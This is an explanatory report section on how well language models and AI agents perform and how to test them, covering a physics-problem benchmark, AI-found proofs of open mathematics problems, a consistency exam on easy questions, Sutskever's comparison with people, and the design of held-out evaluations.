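The researchers converted formulas into numbers so that a program could grade the answers. They tested five agents, i.e. language models with tools for writing and running code, and gave them no hints. Each agent attempted every problem once with web search and once without:

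| Agent | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 of 50 | 26 of 50 |

With web search, Astra cost about $2.33 per problem. The only problem it missed was finding an equation that produces a given curve, which no other agent solved either. The researchers first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but when the experts looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions and Astra's answers were right.

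Chandra and colleagues cannot rule out leaks, because some experts had used AI tools to solve their own problems. But leaks are unlikely to explain much of the result, because when an expert's solution was wrong, a leaked copy would have led Astra to the wrong answer.

Recall still contributed a great deal. Many problems require detailed formulas from particular papers, yet most agents did almost as well without web search. The researchers conclude that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. But the solver also had to adapt the formulas. On the black-string problem, Gemini and GLM had web search and used formulas from the five-dimensional paper that are wrong in four dimensions, while Astra made the necessary changes.

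Solving these problems means applying known techniques to a new case. Chandra and colleagues call them "turn-the-crank" problems and say that the results are sometimes publishable but never pathbreaking. This is still much more than recall, and it resembles combining known parts in new ways, which smaller networks often failed to do.

The sample of 50 problems is small. If it were random, 49 successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 89% to nearly 100%. Some of the problems are also linked, so one mistake can make several answers wrong. One such mistake, an early sign error, largely explains why GLM did worse with web search than without it.

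*PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can derive published results (63 problems) and whether they can work out what follows if the theoretical conditions change (43 problems). Five models solved between 49% and 68% of the derivation problems and, without access to sources, between 19% and 74% of the changed-condition problems. The two sets may differ in difficulty, so the best scores are hard to compare. But the models' scores varied much more on the changed-condition problems, which a benchmark made only of published results would not have shown.

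### Open problems in mathematics

An unsolved problem has no correct published answer that could leak into training data. In late 2026, AI systems settled several famous ones, and their results were novel in different ways.

The invariant subspace problem concerns operators, which are rules that move the points of a space while preserving sums and multiples. A rotation of ordinary space maps its axis onto itself, so the axis is an invariant subspace. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) explains that every operator on a finite-dimensional complex space maps some line into itself. For decades nobody knew whether something similar holds in Hilbert space, which extends ordinary geometry to infinitely many dimensions.

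In December 2026 Anthropic published a proof in which its model Claude constructed an operator that maps no closed subspace into itself except the zero subspace and the whole space. CafeF's *AI tuyên bố giải được bài toán bế tắc hàng chục năm* (2026) describes the operator as the limit of a sequence on ever larger finite-dimensional spaces, with tiny perturbations linking the copies.

*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports an independent rebuild of the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Three proof checkers accepted the rebuilt proof. The audit also confirmed that the formal statement concerns Hilbert spaces, not just the broader class of Banach spaces, for which mathematicians had found counterexamples by the 1980s. Two preprints from 2023 had claimed the opposite result for Hilbert spaces,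 so an answer copied from them would have been wrong.

The construction was new, but it built on recent work. Claude read an OpenAI draft about a weaker version of the problem on 5 November and had a proof by 14 November. Other results involve different degrees of novelty:

- In August 2026 Claude raised the proven minimum share of the Riemann zeta function's zeros that lie on a certain line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic explains that it did so by combining results from several published papers.
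- Claude also found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when certain functions can run in reverse. In The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*, the mathematician Andrew Blumberg calls this the kind of thing he would expect, since there are many polynomials and machines can check them. But mathematicians had had computers for most of the conjecture's history, so speed alone probably doesn't explain the success.
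- A system based on Gemini 4 proved that eight smaller copies of any convex solid are enough to cover it, where the best earlier result was 14. According to Infobae's *Gemini 4 Carbon de Google resolvió un problema matemático de 70 años* (2026), it did this with a new concept, the "shadow boundary", in about six pages of elementary geometry. This is probably the clearest case of a new idea that people can follow.
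- OpenAI's proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4 also contained a result that the company had not announced. Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) describes how outside researchers noticed it. It concerns circuits that check whether all items in a list are different, and shows that they must grow faster than the list. Researchers had sought a bound of this kind since the early 1970s.

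The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026 is harder to classify. The first version had 17 million lines of Lean, and a cleaned-up version has about 76,000. Computers have checked the proof, but the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that nobody yet knows why the theorem is true. So it's too early to tell whether the proof rests on a new idea or on a very long combination of old ones.

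These results rule out the view that language models only repeat their training data. They do not give an error rate, however, because companies announce successes and rarely say how many attempts failed. Internazionale reports that OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours. When a proof checker can reject invalid proofs, failed attempts only cost money. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of producing a valid proof, 500 attempts have a more than 99% chance of producing at least one. A user who asks only once, and cannot check the answer, has a 1% chance of receiving a valid proof.

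### Consistency on easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measures how consistently models answer questions that most people find easy. Its 544 questions come in groups of four close variants. In one question, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and has to count the mugs in front that have no steam rising from them.

The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception, where longer reasoning helped much less than it did on text and symbols.

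Much of the drop follows from the stricter scoring. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The lower figure therefore isn't evidence of a separate weakness, but it matters more to anyone who needs a long series of correct answers.

How Kelly and colleagues selected the questions also matters. They wrote new questions and asked five models from the first half of 2026 each one four times. They kept a question only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. Reviewers also had to agree that the question was simple, that people could easily solve it, and that a failure would look absurd.

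This makes the error rate higher than it would be for easy questions in general. Suppose each model errs 0.1% of the time on 900 candidate questions and 10% of the time on another 100, for an average error rate of about 1.1%. We would expect about 18 of the 900 and 88 of the 100 to pass the filter. The same models would err about 8.3% of the time on these 106 questions. The exam is useful for finding failures, but its scores don't measure how often a model fails on everyday requests.

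Humanity's Last Exam used an even stricter filter, rejecting any question that a leading model could answer. The University of Sydney (2026) explains that this is why the first scores were so much lower than on other tests.

*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* reports results on questions that were not chosen because models had recently failed them. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the median of 21 models answered 93.8% of questions correctly in their published wording. But 18% of the median model's correct answers became wrong under at least one alternative wording, and 64% of its wrong answers became right under at least one. Across models, the share of correct answers that became wrong in this way ranged from 8% to 82%. An average score can thus be accurate and still be a poor guide to whether a model will answer a given question correctly when it is reworded.

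### Sutskever's comparison with people

Ilya Sutskever said in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*) that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". The claim is about both how much data models need and how reliable they are.

On data, Sutskever pointed out that a teenager learns to drive in about ten hours. He granted that evolution may have given people a head start in vision and movement, but argued that people also learn mathematics and programming well, which are far too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. He inferred that people may have a better way of learning.

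None of the results above tests this directly, because they measure what models can do, not how much data they needed. The memorised physics literature fits Sutskever's view, because no physicist has read that much. But a trained model can learn a lot from very little, as Claude did when it went from a draft on a weaker problem to a proof in nine days. Claude's earlier training may explain most of that result, but a mathematician who reads such a draft also has years of training. A fair comparison would count all the earlier learning on both sides, including whatever evolution contributed, and nobody knows how to do that. Sutskever's claim about data remains plausible, and later results have not refuted it.

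Patel added that models are harder to teach, because they need tasks with checkable rewards, whereas a student can pick up a mentor's way of thinking. Later evidence mostly fits this. The great successes of 2026 came in mathematics, where a computer can check every step. Chandra and colleagues, whose physics problems all had checkable answers, observed that agents are poor at switching from a problem that is too hard to a simpler one that is equally interesting. Agents also lacked physicists' sense of which questions are worth asking. Both observations come from experience and conversations, and Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that others may have found differently.

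Sutskever's example of unreliability was a model that fixes one bug but introduces a second, then fixes the second but brings back the first. He called people's robustness "staggering". Results from Humanity's First Exam support him on visual tasks, where even the best models still make mistakes that look absurd to people. However, Kelly (2026), in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, notes significant progress on the exam within six months.

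On specialised calculations, models can now be more reliable than people. In several of the 50 physics problems, the expert's first solution contained an error and Astra's did not. People are also less consistent than Sutskever's remark suggests. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), 70 people answered everyday reasoning questions and later retried the ones they had got wrong. Their first and second answers agreed only moderately. This is limited evidence, because it doesn't show how often people make mistakes on questions they can normally answer. Still, "dramatically worse than people" no longer holds as a general statement about reliability, because the comparison depends on the task.

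### Held-out tests for open-ended work

A language model has no fixed distribution of cases. Users ask for things as different as contracts and programs, and their requests change as models improve. A test on physics problems or coffee mugs can't measure a model's average performance on these requests, and Nickel's theorem gives a further reason to doubt that passively collected data could.

A company can still define a narrower distribution, such as the tasks its own staff will give the model. If it draws a random sample of these tasks and grades the results, Hoeffding's inequality applies to the average grade. Tasks from the past month are unlikely to have leaked into the training data, especially if they come from private documents. The company can compare two models on the same tasks, repeat each task several times, and vary the wording to measure consistency.

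Testing for rare failures requires many more tasks. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails on fewer than 1% of tasks, the company needs about 300 random tasks without a single failure. To show that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, it needs about 3,000. Running the same 300 tasks ten times is not enough, because the repeats add no new kinds of task.

Grading is often the hardest part of an evaluation. If three of 50 reference answers are wrong, a perfect model scores 94%, and a legal opinion or a research plan may have no reference answer at all. In mathematics, a proof checker avoids this problem by verifying each result separately, and a checked proof is correct whatever the model's average error. Automatic tests partly solve the problem for programs, but a program can pass them all and still do the wrong thing.

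New test questions also become less useful over time. Chandra and colleagues have published their problems, and the solution to one appeared in the literature soon after their experiments. Kelly and colleagues have released only about a fifth of their questions, which should keep the rest useful for longer. Even a secret test needs replacing when people start using a model for new kinds of work.
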